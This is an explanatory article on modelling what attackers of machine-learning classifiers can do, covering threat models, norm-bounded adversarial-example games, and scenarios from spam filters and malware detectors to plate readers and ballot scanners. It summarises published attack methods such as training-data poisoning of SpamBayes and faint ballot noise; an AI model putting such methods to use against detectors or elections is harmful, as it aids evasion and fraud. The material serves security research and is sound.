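# Modelling what attackers of machine-learning systems can actually do

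## What an attacker's action space is

An attacker's action space is the set of inputs and other moves available to someone who wants a particular machine-learning system to fail. For a spammer facing an email filter, it contains every message the spammer could send that would still sell something. For a thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition, it contains anything the thief can hold up to the camera. The idea belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of how learned systems behave when someone is trying to make them fail. It matters there because a claim that a system is secure means very little unless it specifies which moves the system is secure against.

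### Classifiers, errors and adversarial examples

Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are programs that take an input (an email, a photograph, a piece of software) and return one label from a fixed list. A machine-learning classifier gets its rule from training data, a large collection of examples, usually with the right labels attached. In security work there are often just two labels, harmful and harmless. A false negative lets a harmful input through, and a false positive blocks a harmless one. Developers test the classifier on labelled examples held back from training, and the share it gets wrong is the test error.

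Test error predicts future performance only if future inputs come from the same source as the test examples and are independent of one another. Attackers break both conditions, as Goodfellow explained in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), the written version of a keynote lecture. They can send unusual inputs, and once they find one that the model gets wrong, they can send it repeatedly. So a spam filter with a test error of 1% could fail every time against one spammer.

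Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", prefers to define it broadly, as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The input need not resemble any other input. Goodfellow counts a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag. He chose the setting because it was strange, and a state-of-the-art vision model tagged the photograph only as "material". The attempt does not have to succeed either. If only successes counted, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could use it to compare models.

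Many papers use the term "adversarial example" more narrowly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced it for images altered too slightly for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it to mean small worst-case changes to examples from a dataset, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines it in much the same way. The narrow definition excludes a spam message that someone writes from scratch to beat a filter.

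A threat model describes the kind of attacker a defender has in mind. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual four parts. The goal is what the attacker wants, which may be one specific wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted one). Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the model and its data. Capabilities are what the attacker can do, and strategy is how the attacker uses that knowledge and those capabilities. The action space is the full list of these capabilities, written as a set of available moves.

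### Moves, knowledge and search in one spam filter

These parts are easy to confuse, so this section takes them one at a time, using the open-source spam filter SpamBayes as an example. SpamBayes splits a message into tokens (roughly, words) and scores each token by how often it has appeared in spam and in ordinary mail. It then combines the scores as if the tokens were independent and, depending on the result, labels the message spam, not spam or unsure. Suppose a spammer wants to advertise watches to someone who uses SpamBayes.

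Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the sender of an email controls its content completely, but cannot fully determine its route or arrival time, and has no control over the information that mail relays add. The spammer can therefore include or leave out any token, but the message must still carry its payload, here a readable pitch for watches. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues point out in *The security of machine learning* (2010) that disguise also has a practical limit, since a heavily disguised advertisement probably sells fewer watches.

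The action space also includes attempts to corrupt the filter's training, as well as attempts to get individual messages past it. SpamBayes learns from incoming mail, so the spammer can influence its training by sending messages. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes useless by controlling only 1% of the training messages. One version of the attack sends mail containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words. After training on that mail, the filter starts to block legitimate messages, the annoyed user turns it off, and the watch advertisements arrive unfiltered.

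An attacker's knowledge helps in choosing an action but does not add to the set of available actions. Huang and colleagues divide this knowledge into knowledge of the learning algorithm, of the features (the quantities the model computes from an input, here the presence or absence of each token) and of the data. The SpamBayes source code is public, so our spammer knows the algorithm and the features. The recipient's mailbox is mostly hidden, although the spammer may know what language the recipient reads and which words are common in it.

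The attack algorithm does the picking. One spammer might swap suspicious words for synonyms by guesswork, while another adds words that are common in ordinary mail and rare in spam. A third might do it by calculus, with a method that Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first published in 2013. Write $g(x)$ for the classifier's internal score on a message $x$, with negative values meaning "legitimate". Starting from the message $x^0$ that the attacker would like to send, the method looks for

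$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max},$$

that is, the most innocent-looking message within a distance $d_{\max}$ of the original. For spam, $d$ could count altered words, on the reasoning that too many alterations destroy the meaning. The method moves $x$ in small steps in the direction that lowers $g$ fastest, and pulls it back whenever it strays beyond the limit.

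Biggio and colleagues ran this with two kinds of attacker. The first knows the trained classifier and can compute $g$ directly. The second doesn't, so it collects similar data, trains a substitute classifier on it and attacks the substitute's score $\hat g$. Both attackers have the same constraint, and therefore the same moves, and differ only in what they know. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, uses separate notation for knowledge and moves. $\theta$ stands for the attacker's knowledge, and $\Omega(A)$ for the possible modifications of an initial set of attack samples $A$. The attacker's strategy is to choose from $\Omega(A)$ whatever best serves its goal given $\theta$.

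The separation matters because a defender acts on each part differently. Keeping the training data secret reduces the attacker's knowledge, and capping how many messages an account may send shrinks the action space. Watching one attack algorithm fail does neither, though the defender learns something about that algorithm. The action space may still contain a better message for the next spammer to find.

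Researchers usually grade an attacker's knowledge with terms such as "white-box" and "black-box". White-box access means full knowledge of the model. Black-box access here means that the attacker can only submit inputs and see some response. Definitions of "black-box" vary: Apruzzese and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows nothing, while *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) uses it for one with "extremely limited knowledge" and calls the cases in between "gray-box". Goodfellow asks authors to spell out what they mean, including whether the attacker knows which learning algorithm the defender used, whether the attacker can send probes, and whether the reply contains only a label or also the model's probabilities.

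Probing a system is an action that also adds to the attacker's knowledge, so a description of black-box access needs to include a query budget. This is the number of attempts an attacker can make before being stopped or running out of money. A social media site that bans people the first time they upload a forbidden picture leaves them a budget of about one.

### The norm-bounded game

Research on defending image classifiers settled on one particular set of rules. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found them, often unstated, in well over fifty papers. The attacker receives an image at random and may change it slightly, and wins if the classifier then gets it wrong. In symbols, the attacker looks for

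$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y).$$

Here $x$ is the starting point, an image drawn at random from the data and written as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. The change $\delta$ is another list of the same length, which the attacker adds to $x$ pixel by pixel. The norm $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change. Several norms are in use. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and $\ell_0$ (not strictly a norm) is the number of changed pixels. The limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the change is fixed in advance. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's output on the altered image moves away from $y$, and "arg max" denotes the permitted $\delta$ that makes the loss largest.

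The score for the whole game is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\mathbb{1}\big(f(x + \delta_{\text{adv}}) \ne y\big)\,\big],$$

where $f$ is the classifier, the indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over random images. If an attacker fools the classifier on 4,000 of 10,000 test images, the score is 0.4. The literature often calls this quantity "adversarial robustness", which is confusing, because it is an error rate and higher is worse. Robust accuracy is one minus it, 60% in this example.

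The score is an average over starting points, so a good score guarantees nothing about any particular image. Finding the true maximum is NP-hard in general (no known method does it efficiently in every case), so researchers use approximate searches. If the search misses the worst $\delta$, the measured error is too low and the defence looks better than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported. On their account, those defences had exploited weaknesses in standard search procedures without removing the damaging inputs, which was also the spam defender's mistake.

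Researchers use this game because it gives them the correct label for each altered image without paying people to label them all, which would be slow and expensive. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the altered image still shows whatever the original showed, so the label $y$ still applies. Goodfellow gives this as the real purpose of the norm limit. He would like $\varepsilon$ to be as large as possible without changing the class, and he thinks it is a misunderstanding to treat the limit as a model of what people can see. In his lecture he calls the set-up a "toy game" that is good for basic research because it is clear and hard, but is not a model of real security problems.

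### How the field came to skip a step

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks on learning systems along three axes: whether the attacker influences training or only probes the finished model, whether the attack targets particular inputs or any that will do, and whether it lets bad inputs through or makes the system unusable. In a 2010 paper, they turned this scheme into a formal game between attacker and defender. They also described a procedure they considered standard in computer security, which is to identify the classes of attack, evaluate the system against them, and then strengthen it. In 2011, Huang and colleagues distinguished an attacker who can insert a few wholly invented data points from one who can alter every point but only slightly, and asked analysts to justify which they assume for each application. A spammer is the first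 kind of attacker, while someone adding traffic to a network that others are also using is closer to the second.

The image results came from a study of odd properties of neural networks by Szegedy and colleagues, whose introduction mentions no attacker. They looked for the smallest change $r$ (measured by $\ell_2$) that would make a network give an image $x$ a chosen wrong label. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, alterations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 were enough to reduce accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that the researchers had trained separately, so an attacker might not need any access to the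 target model. These results alarmed people, and a large literature on defences followed.

In June 2018 Goodfellow advised researchers to begin by defining a game, with an action space and a cost function for each side. The defender's actions might include refusing to classify a suspicious input. The attacker's cost function need not mirror the defender's. For example, someone trying to sneak into a secure building gains only by being mistaken for a person with access. He also wanted researchers to state who moves first. A defender who can train on the attack will usually win, whereas one who commits first faces an attacker who adapts.

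Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues published their critique a month later. They wrote that papers on defences against small image changes routinely claimed a security motive but seldom described an attacker who would be limited to such changes. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. They also knew of no applied work that used the small-change restriction to secure a real system and included a threat model. They advised that security-motivated work "should first build a better understanding of the attacker action space" and should not neglect simple, likely attacks such as random transformations. Apruzzese and colleagues share their aim but object that the critique deals mostly with computer vision and deep learning, and with papers from before 2018.

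There is a reasonable case for starting from the worst attacker one can imagine. Barreno and colleagues chose in 2010 to err towards overestimating the attacker, which they say is common in security research. Huang and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. This approach works when the stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can, because a defence that holds against the stronger then also holds against the weaker, and nobody needs to model the weaker one's actions in detail.

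The norm-bounded game doesn't satisfy that condition for most attackers one would worry about. Its white-box form gives the attacker complete knowledge but very few moves, whereas a spammer has partial knowledge and an enormous number of moves, including messages written from scratch. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel, which a viewer would barely notice, usually counts as a large change in these norms and so falls outside the game. A model could get a perfect score without being tested on that shift or anything else beyond $\varepsilon$.

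That is an argument for knowing the action space. It doesn't show that mapping it *first* leads to better defences, which would need evidence from practice. Maps can be wrong, and parts of them are hard to draw (no formula decides whether an altered picture still shows the same person). Goodfellow, in a note to the joint paper, also holds that basic research on small changes may matter for security later. Evidence for mapping first would be that defences built from a map did better against the attacks that actually came than defences built without one. It would count against the idea if general worst-case training did just as well, or if attackers kept doing things the maps left out.

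## Five kinds of limit on what an attacker can submit

In the norm-bounded game, the attacker receives a random image and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues asked who would be in that position outside a research paper. They sorted attackers by what each can submit, wrote short scenarios for the resulting cases, and then examined the scenarios other papers had used to justify the game. They argue from examples and did not count attacks, and they describe their own scenarios as sketches that fall short of a full understanding of any one system.

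The five kinds of limit differ mainly in whether the attacker chooses the starting point and in what the finished input must do besides causing the model to make a mistake.

| Case | Who picks the starting point | Condition on the finished input | Whom the attacker must fool besides the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Chance: the attacker gets a random draw from the data | Nobody can tell it from the original | A person comparing it with the original |
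| Content-preserving perturbation | Chance, as above | It still clearly shows or says the same thing | Nobody |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker, who may also start from nothing | It seems to a person to be a real input | A person watching or listening |
| Content- or payload-constrained input | The attacker, who may also start from nothing | It delivers the payload | Nobody, as a rule |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker, who may also start from nothing | None | Nobody |

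Under content preservation, an attacker who receives a photograph of a particular cat must submit a picture of that same cat, whereas an attacker with a content constraint may submit a picture of any cat. The indistinguishable case also has a looser version, in which a person sometimes notices the change. In any of the five cases, the attacker may also face physical limits. An attacker who has to print a picture or wear a disguise has fewer options than one who uploads a file.

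Only some of the cases can be ranked by the strength of the attacker. Every indistinguishable change preserves content, so a defence that withstood all content-preserving changes would also withstand all indistinguishable ones. But a film mirrored and shrunk into a corner of the screen preserves its content and looks suspicious, so tests that use only non-suspicious inputs might never include it.

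### Whom the attacker has to fool

A pirate might stream a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid. A model compares streams with the copyrighted original, so the pirate has to alter the video until the model no longer recognises it. The pirate can't start from a different video, because the audience wants this fight. But the viewers also want the stream to stay up, so they will tolerate odd cropping or a thick border as long as they can follow the boxing. Pirates already use similar tricks. Gilmer and colleagues mention re-filming a television screen, and cite a report that pirates hid films inside 360-degree videos.

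Someone who posts intimate pictures of another person to harass them faces the same limit. The pictures have to get past a social network's filter and still clearly show the victim. The people who see them are neither helping the attacker nor guarding anything, and a visible alteration doesn't spoil the attack. (The lines that Gilmer and colleagues drew across handwritten digits, to test a well-known defence, imitate this kind of freedom.)

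In the voice assistant scenario, an attacker hides a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement so that a smart speaker unlocks a security system or buys something. The sound needs a disguise only if somebody is in the room listening. Even then, the disguise helps only if the speaker obeys without answering aloud, because a spoken confirmation would reveal the attack. An attacker who doesn't mind the confirmation presumably wouldn't mind an odd noise either, and is then unconstrained.

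Even under both assumptions, it isn't obvious which sounds arouse suspicion. Some researchers had built commands out of noise that people couldn't understand, and others had altered clean recordings so slightly that the result was 99% similar to the original. Gilmer and colleagues think that whether a householder would find the near-copy much less suspicious than a brief burst of noise depends on where the device is.

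In the face-recognition scenario, the owner of an area has banned a group of people and put their faces in a camera system's database, and the group wants to get any one of its members inside. Guards at the site don't know all the banned faces, but they make sure everyone's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. The group can choose which member goes, and that person can use any disguise that passes for an ordinary, mostly uncovered face. The disguise needn't resemble the face underneath, which the guards have never seen, so a limit on the distance from a starting point would make no sense here. Without the guards, the attackers could wear whatever they liked.

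A spammer's message has to sell something and malware has to run, but neither has to resemble any earlier message or program. Spammers sometimes put their text in a picture, and Gilmer and colleagues reproduce one such picture, composed from scratch to avoid detection. Malware doesn't have to look like anything to a human, so its authors can use any program that compiles and does the damage. Sophisticated authors already encrypt the harmful part and randomise the code that decrypts it. Companies often deploy statistical malware detectors on the assumption that a motivated author can beat them. They may use the detectors against unsophisticated attackers or to route samples to the right human expert.

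A thief trying to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone is unconstrained, because the input doesn't have to deliver a payload or fool a guard. Gilmer and colleagues cite reports of successful attacks on the iPhone X, which checks a depth map of the face as well as a picture.

### Cheaper ways to get the same result

Gilmer and colleagues chose those scenarios because they were plausible. They found the stories in the papers they were criticising less convincing, partly because they also asked whether the attacker in each one, given their goal, would bother with machine learning at all.

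The most common example was a stop sign altered subtly so that a self-driving car ignores it. But an attacker doesn't have to be subtle. The signs that Evtimov and co-authors made to fool a classifier were conspicuous, and even those took much more skill than putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down. Knocking the sign down works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of the car's software. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post on the critique, adds the option of dangling a fake tree branch in front of the sign. Wind also blows signs over, so self-driving cars need a control system that can handle a missing sign, and such a system would make the subtle attack less effective too.

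Gilmer and colleagues deny that the attack needs subtlety, but accept that subtlety can strengthen it. The next person to pass can see that a sign is lying on the ground, while a doctored sign might stay up for weeks.

In the cheque story, an attacker writes a cheque that a cash machine's classifier reads as a larger sum than the one on the paper. A teller who compares the image with the transaction will see the mismatch, and the bank will reverse the payment. An ordinary forgery, where a person would also read the false amount, might well go undetected for longer.

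The spectacles that make a face-recognition system take the wearer for a specific person with access have a similar problem. If a guard is on duty, a high-quality prosthetic disguise is better because it fools the guard as well as the camera. The guard may also compare each visitor with the photograph that the system brings up. If the guard doesn't, the wearer only has to look ordinary, which makes this a non-suspicious case. Two further papers had defended malware detectors against an attacker who changes a few features of a randomly chosen malicious program. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would limit themselves to a few changes or to a randomly chosen program.

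The licence plate story has changed most since 2018. In the original version, a driver alters a plate almost invisibly to avoid tickets from traffic cameras. A misreading would only send the photograph to a human reviewer, so the driver would do better with simulated mud, a retractable cover or a clear spray meant to overexpose the photograph. But American cameras now log ordinary traffic as well. Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, cites an advocacy group's count of more than 130,000 automated readers, which capture billions of plates a month. People can hardly review all of those by eye, so a misreading now helps the driver more than it did.

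The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* describes a pattern by Benn Jordan, a musician and engineer, that leaves a license plate legible to people but makes plate-reading software misread or miss it. A driver has a good reason to keep the pattern faint, because police officers look at plates too. According to Carscoops, a Florida law on devices that stop cameras from capturing a plate may cover Jordan's sticker, although most people probably couldn't spot it without help. Avoiding police attention is a better motive for near-invisible changes than the one Gilmer and colleagues rejected, but it doesn't limit the driver to such changes, since a more visible pattern would also work until an officer objected.

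Other opponents of the cameras don't hide anything. Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* covers clothes by the designer Kate Rose that are printed with imitation plates for the readers to pick up. The clothes aren't a modified version of any starting input. In 2026 Bill Swearingen, a security professional, drove a Toyota covered in a computer-generated pattern past a camera made by the company Flock. TechSpot quotes his claim that it worked, but the video of the test had not yet appeared. Anderson found from local news reports that vandals in at least 36 states have sawn down, painted or shot at Flock cameras. One man in Minnesota legally blocks a camera with a sign taped to a roof rake.

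Sawing down a camera needs no machine learning, but it isn't quite a substitute for Jordan's pattern, because it is a serious crime, stops the camera from recording anybody, and leaves the next one working. A driver who wants to pass hundreds of cameras unrecorded has to alter the car.

Working through a story can show that an assumption doesn't fit it, and finding one easier route is often enough. It can't show how often people attack or which of the available routes they take. For example, nobody could have arrived at the figure of 36 states just by thinking about plates in 2018. The answer can also change when the system does, as it did here once the cameras were used for more than tickets.

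### Why a norm is a poor stand-in for perception

Suppose that an attacker really did have to go unnoticed. A limit on $\|\delta\|$ would still describe that attacker's options badly, as a small example shows. Take an image of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half is black (value 0) and whose right half is white (value 1). Shift it one pixel to the right, filling the gap with black, and a single column of 100 pixels turns from white to black. Now go back to the original and stamp a black square of 10 by 10 pixels in the middle of the white half. That also turns 100 pixels from white to black. For both changes

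$$\|\delta\|_0 = 100, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{100 \times 1^2} = 10, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = 1.$$

Almost everyone would notice the square, but few would notice the shift. No limit on these norms can allow one and forbid the other, because the norms depend on the sizes of the pixel changes and not on where the changes fall. Raising $\varepsilon$ enough to allow the shift therefore allows the square too. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a demonstration by Wang and Bovik in which versions of a photograph at the same $\ell_2$ distance from the original look very different from one another.

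Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether people judge changes to an image by a norm. They showed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat to 68 online workers and kept the results of the 42 who passed every attention check. Each participant increased a distortion step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different. The just-noticeable versions of a photograph lay at different distances from it, whereas they should all lie at the same distance if people judged by a norm. For the panda, the median $\ell_1$ distance (the sum of the sizes of all the changes) was about 1,070,000 for a distortion taken from a standard attack and about 8,900 for changes to 96 scattered pixels.

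A second comparison deals with the whole family of norms at once. If $s$ colour values all change by the same amount $a$, then

$$\|\delta\|_p = a\,s^{1/p}.$$

Two distortions with the same $s$ should therefore become noticeable at the same $a$, whatever $p$ is. But when 288 values were changed in the cat image, the median participant noticed changes around the eyes at $a = 37$ and scattered changes only at $a = 62$ (colour values run from 0 to 255), because people look at eyes. These participants also knew that a change was coming and could go back to the original at any time, which a real inspector often can't do. What people notice depends on how long they have and how hard they are looking, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, and no function of the pixels alone can include those factors.

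Large changes can also be hard to spot. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), workers saw an original image and an altered version for three seconds and picked the more realistic one. They chose the altered version 47.6% of the time when the attack had changed its colours and 43.3% when it had changed its textures, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that removing a few important edges can alter what people see even when the change is small in norm. Goodfellow used the limit to keep the original label valid, which therefore requires a very small $\varepsilon$.

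In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) evaluated fifteen existing measures of image fidelity against human scores as possible replacements for the norms. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that LPIPS, a distance computed with a neural network, correlates well with how visible an attack is. Sen and colleagues had found that a neural-network measure didn't fit their data, but the two results needn't conflict, because a measure can correlate with visibility across many attacks and still give different values to two changes that people find equally hard to see. Using a neural network to judge the weaknesses of neural networks is also somewhat circular, which bothers Gilmer and colleagues.

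*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) instead proposed a contest that relies on human judges. Attackers may submit any picture that is unmistakably a bird or a bicycle, and they win if the judges agree unanimously on the label while the model confidently gives the other one. The model may abstain, though not on more than 20% of a set of ordinary pictures. Despite the title, attackers are restricted, because every picture must contain a clear bird or bicycle. In the terms of Gilmer and colleagues, this is a content constraint. Attackers need not start from a given picture or stay within a set distance of one. Enforcing the constraint requires paying judges, which is partly why the organisers planned to cap each team at ten attacks a day.

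### Looking for an attack that has to be invisible

Gilmer and colleagues reported finding no compelling case for indistinguishability, but they did not claim that stealth is useless. An attacker may want to deny the attack later, or to use the same method for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't succeed with an invisible change can try a more visible one or another starting point, and may still succeed. They also allowed that a real case might turn up. A search by five people in 2018 is weak evidence that none exists, so later candidates are worth examining.

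Many later papers assume the requirement without offering a candidate. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls it "necessary" that attacks on text be imperceptible. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) says that many applications require it because it keeps the content of the input unchanged. That is a reason to trust the label, but not evidence of what an attacker needs. Papers probably assume the requirement partly out of habit. In the survey by Sen and colleagues, 27 of 32 papers measured attacks with pixel norms, and half of those did so because other papers had. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* guesses that small perturbations are popular because one short equation defines them and using them requires no knowledge of the application.

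*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that printed photographs with very small alterations can defeat a classifier, whereas earlier physical attacks had usually relied on obvious patterns. This gives attackers a new option but doesn't show that any of them have to use it. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) describes the benefit of stealth more modestly, as a lower risk of detection.

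The most direct reply to Gilmer and colleagues comes from Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018). In *AdVersarial*, they study ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance, and call them a "perfect example" of a setting that fits the standard assumptions. The blocker runs in the user's browser, so a publisher or ad network can download and study it, which amounts to white-box access. The ad network has to show the advertisement it has, so it can't keep trying new ones until one evades the blocker, and the user shouldn't notice any change. For two neural networks that classify advertisements, changing each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range was enough to evade detection every time.

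Their argument convincingly justifies its assumptions about white-box access and the starting point, which many other attack scenarios fail to do. It also explains fairly well why simpler attacks would not be enough. Facebook already scrambles the code behind its "Sponsored" labels. This defeats blockers that read page code and doesn't inconvenience users, but it fails against a blocker that uses only the displayed page.

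Invisibility is harder to justify as a strict limit. Users never see the unaltered advertisement, and the advertiser wants them to see the altered one. The publisher needs an advertisement that doesn't look broken or annoy people, which is closer to a non-suspicious input with a payload. People evidently tolerate some visible variation, since Tramèr and colleagues mention that many versions of the standard AdChoices logo are in use despite the official guidelines. Even in this setting, a norm limit excludes some changes that users wouldn't notice. Tramèr and colleagues had to exempt one of their own attacks from the limit because it adds at most three empty rows or columns to the logo.

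*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) has an attacker post harmless images, altered so that an AI system's safety filter blocks them. It treats invisibility as a constraint because users might otherwise notice the tampering and stop sharing the images. But people often share pictures with captions and heavy photo filters, so a visible change that looked deliberate might work just as well. In image cloaking, people alter their own photographs to defeat face recognition, so they decide how much damage to accept. An attacker who covertly poisons training data is more constrained if a person checks the data, but the altered pictures only have to look normal unless that person has the originals to compare.

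Elections come closest to setting a hard limit. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) consider a model that decides whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. An attacker takes over a ballot printer and adds faint noise to the blank bubble beside candidate A, so that the model counts it as filled. A ballot with the race left blank then counts as a vote for A without the voter knowing, while a ballot already marked for A still counts for A. A ballot for candidate B now seems to have two marks, and in the version they analyse, officials discard it.

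Suppose B has a share $p_b$ of the ballots and leads A by $\Delta$. If the noise always works and the attacker alters a fraction $p_c$ of the ballots, B's expected lead becomes

$$\Delta - p_c\,(1 + \Delta - p_b).$$

With B on 50% and A on 48%, the lead disappears when $p_c = 0.02/0.52$, or about 3.8%. In an election with 100,000 ballots, roughly 3,850 voters would have to handle an altered ballot without any of them reporting it, and the attacker has only one attempt. Voters can also compare the altered bubble with clean ones on the same sheet. A smudge on one ballot might pass for a printing fault, but that is unlikely if thousands of ballots have a smudge in the same place.

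So an attacker with this plan does need to be stealthy, but faint noise wouldn't hide everything. Half of the altered ballots in this example would come from B's supporters, which means about 1,900 discarded votes that officials might want to explain. A hand count would find one mark on each of those ballots. Kamal and colleagues ran their experiments on models they had trained themselves, not on any used in US elections.

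## Formal models of access, cost and workable inputs

Malware can take any form as long as it still does its damage. That describes an action space, but not precisely enough for a tester to search it for the worst input. The tester needs a rule for deciding whether the attacker could really submit any given input. For images, a norm limit provides such a rule, though often the wrong one. Software and web pages are harder because the classifier works on a list of numbers that other code has computed from the program or page.

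### Real objects and their feature vectors

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) uses "problem space" for the set of real objects (apps, PDF files, web pages) and "feature space" for the set of numerical vectors that represent them. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its feature vector $x = \varphi(z)$. The paper's main target is DREBIN, a classifier for Android malware. Each feature is 1 if the app contains a certain component, such as a permission or a web address, and 0 otherwise.

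An attacker who works in feature space can calculate which zeros to turn into ones. But the attacker has to submit an app, and there may be no working app with the resulting features. Suppose the malware would pass as harmless if it contained one more function call. To add the call, the attacker also needs code that builds its parameters and imports whatever it depends on, and that code may turn on other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as $\eta$. An attacker who aims for $x + \delta$ therefore ends up at $x + \delta + \eta$. The extra features may help or hurt the attacker, and the same addition can have different side effects in different apps, so the attacker usually can't work them out in advance.

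This is the inverse feature-mapping problem. It hardly arises with images, where an attacker can set each pixel independently. With software, the attacker has to search among real programs, either by making random edits and learning which ones help or by using the feature-space calculation as a rough guide to the next edit.

Pierazzi and colleagues define a workable input by four constraints. The available transformations $\mathcal{T}$ are the edits the attacker can make, for example adding code but not removing any. The second constraint is preserved meaning. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs do the same thing, so they use a set of tests $\Upsilon$ and treat two objects as equivalent if they give the same result on every test. Plausibility is a further set of tests $\Pi$, usually by human inspection, of whether the object looks genuine. The last constraint is robustness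 to preprocessing, where $\Lambda$ is the set of clean-up operations the system may run before classifying anything, such as compressing a picture or deleting unused code. The attacker then looks for the sequence of edits $T$ that solves

$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} f_t\big(\varphi(T(z))\big)$$

subject to

$$[\![z]\!]^{\tau} = [\![T(z)]\!]^{\tau}, \qquad \pi(T(z)) = 1, \qquad \lambda(T(z)) = T(z)$$

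for every $\tau$ in $\Upsilon$, $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and $\lambda$ in $\Lambda$. Here $f_t$ is a score that falls below zero when the classifier gives the label $t$ that the attacker wants, and $[\![z]\!]^{\tau}$ is the behaviour of $z$ under test $\tau$.

Most of the cases that Gilmer and colleagues described in words fit this scheme. The pirate streaming a boxing match needs tests in $\Upsilon$, to check that viewers can follow the fight, and none in $\Pi$, while the banned group trying to walk past guards needs tests only in $\Pi$. A spammer who writes a message from scratch fits less well, since the formula begins with an existing object $z$.

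The condition on preprocessing is too strict. It requires preprocessing to leave the object unchanged, but an attacker only needs the object to fool the classifier afterwards. Compression slightly alters most pictures, so taken literally, the condition would exclude attacks that still work after compression.

Writing down the constraints on workable inputs exposed faults in earlier attacks on Android malware detectors. One attack added permissions that the app never used, which a defender can find and remove. Another left traces that simple checks could spot without machine learning. A third may have changed what the programs did, which could explain why so many of the altered apps failed. To avoid these faults, Pierazzi and colleagues designed an attack that transplants working code from harmless apps into the malware and deletes none of the malware's own code.

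Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), replace all five verbal cases with a single function $D$, a "distinguisher", which should return 1 for adversarial inputs and 0 for ordinary ones. They treat norms and similarity measures as approximations to a distinguisher with human abilities. The notation is tidy, but someone still has to build $D$. $D$ also represents only what the defender can detect, so an input for which it returns 0 may still be useless to the attacker, such as malware that no longer runs.

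### Where in the system the attacker can act

The inverse feature-mapping problem affects an attacker outside the system, while *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) considers an attacker inside it. The paper studies detectors of phishing pages, which imitate legitimate websites to steal passwords. Such a detector takes in a page, extracts features such as the length of the web address, checks that the features are valid, and passes them to a model.

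Suppose a phishing page has an address of 40 characters and a shorter one would look less suspicious. Any phisher can move the page to a shorter address. Someone who can write to the detector's preprocessing code can leave the address alone and make the detector record a length of 20. Someone who can write to the feature vector after the validity checks, just before the model reads it, can set the length to 0, which no real page has. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan argue that changing the page costs the attacker far less than tampering with the preprocessing, which in turn costs less than tampering with the model's input, but they don't give figures for these costs.

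They use this ranking to defend older experiments that altered feature vectors directly. Pierazzi and colleagues had objected that such vectors might not correspond to any real object. This doesn't matter for an attacker with write access, such as a criminal who has taken over a computer that runs its own phishing detector. The older experiments are therefore valid tests of this kind of attacker, who is rarer and needs more resources.

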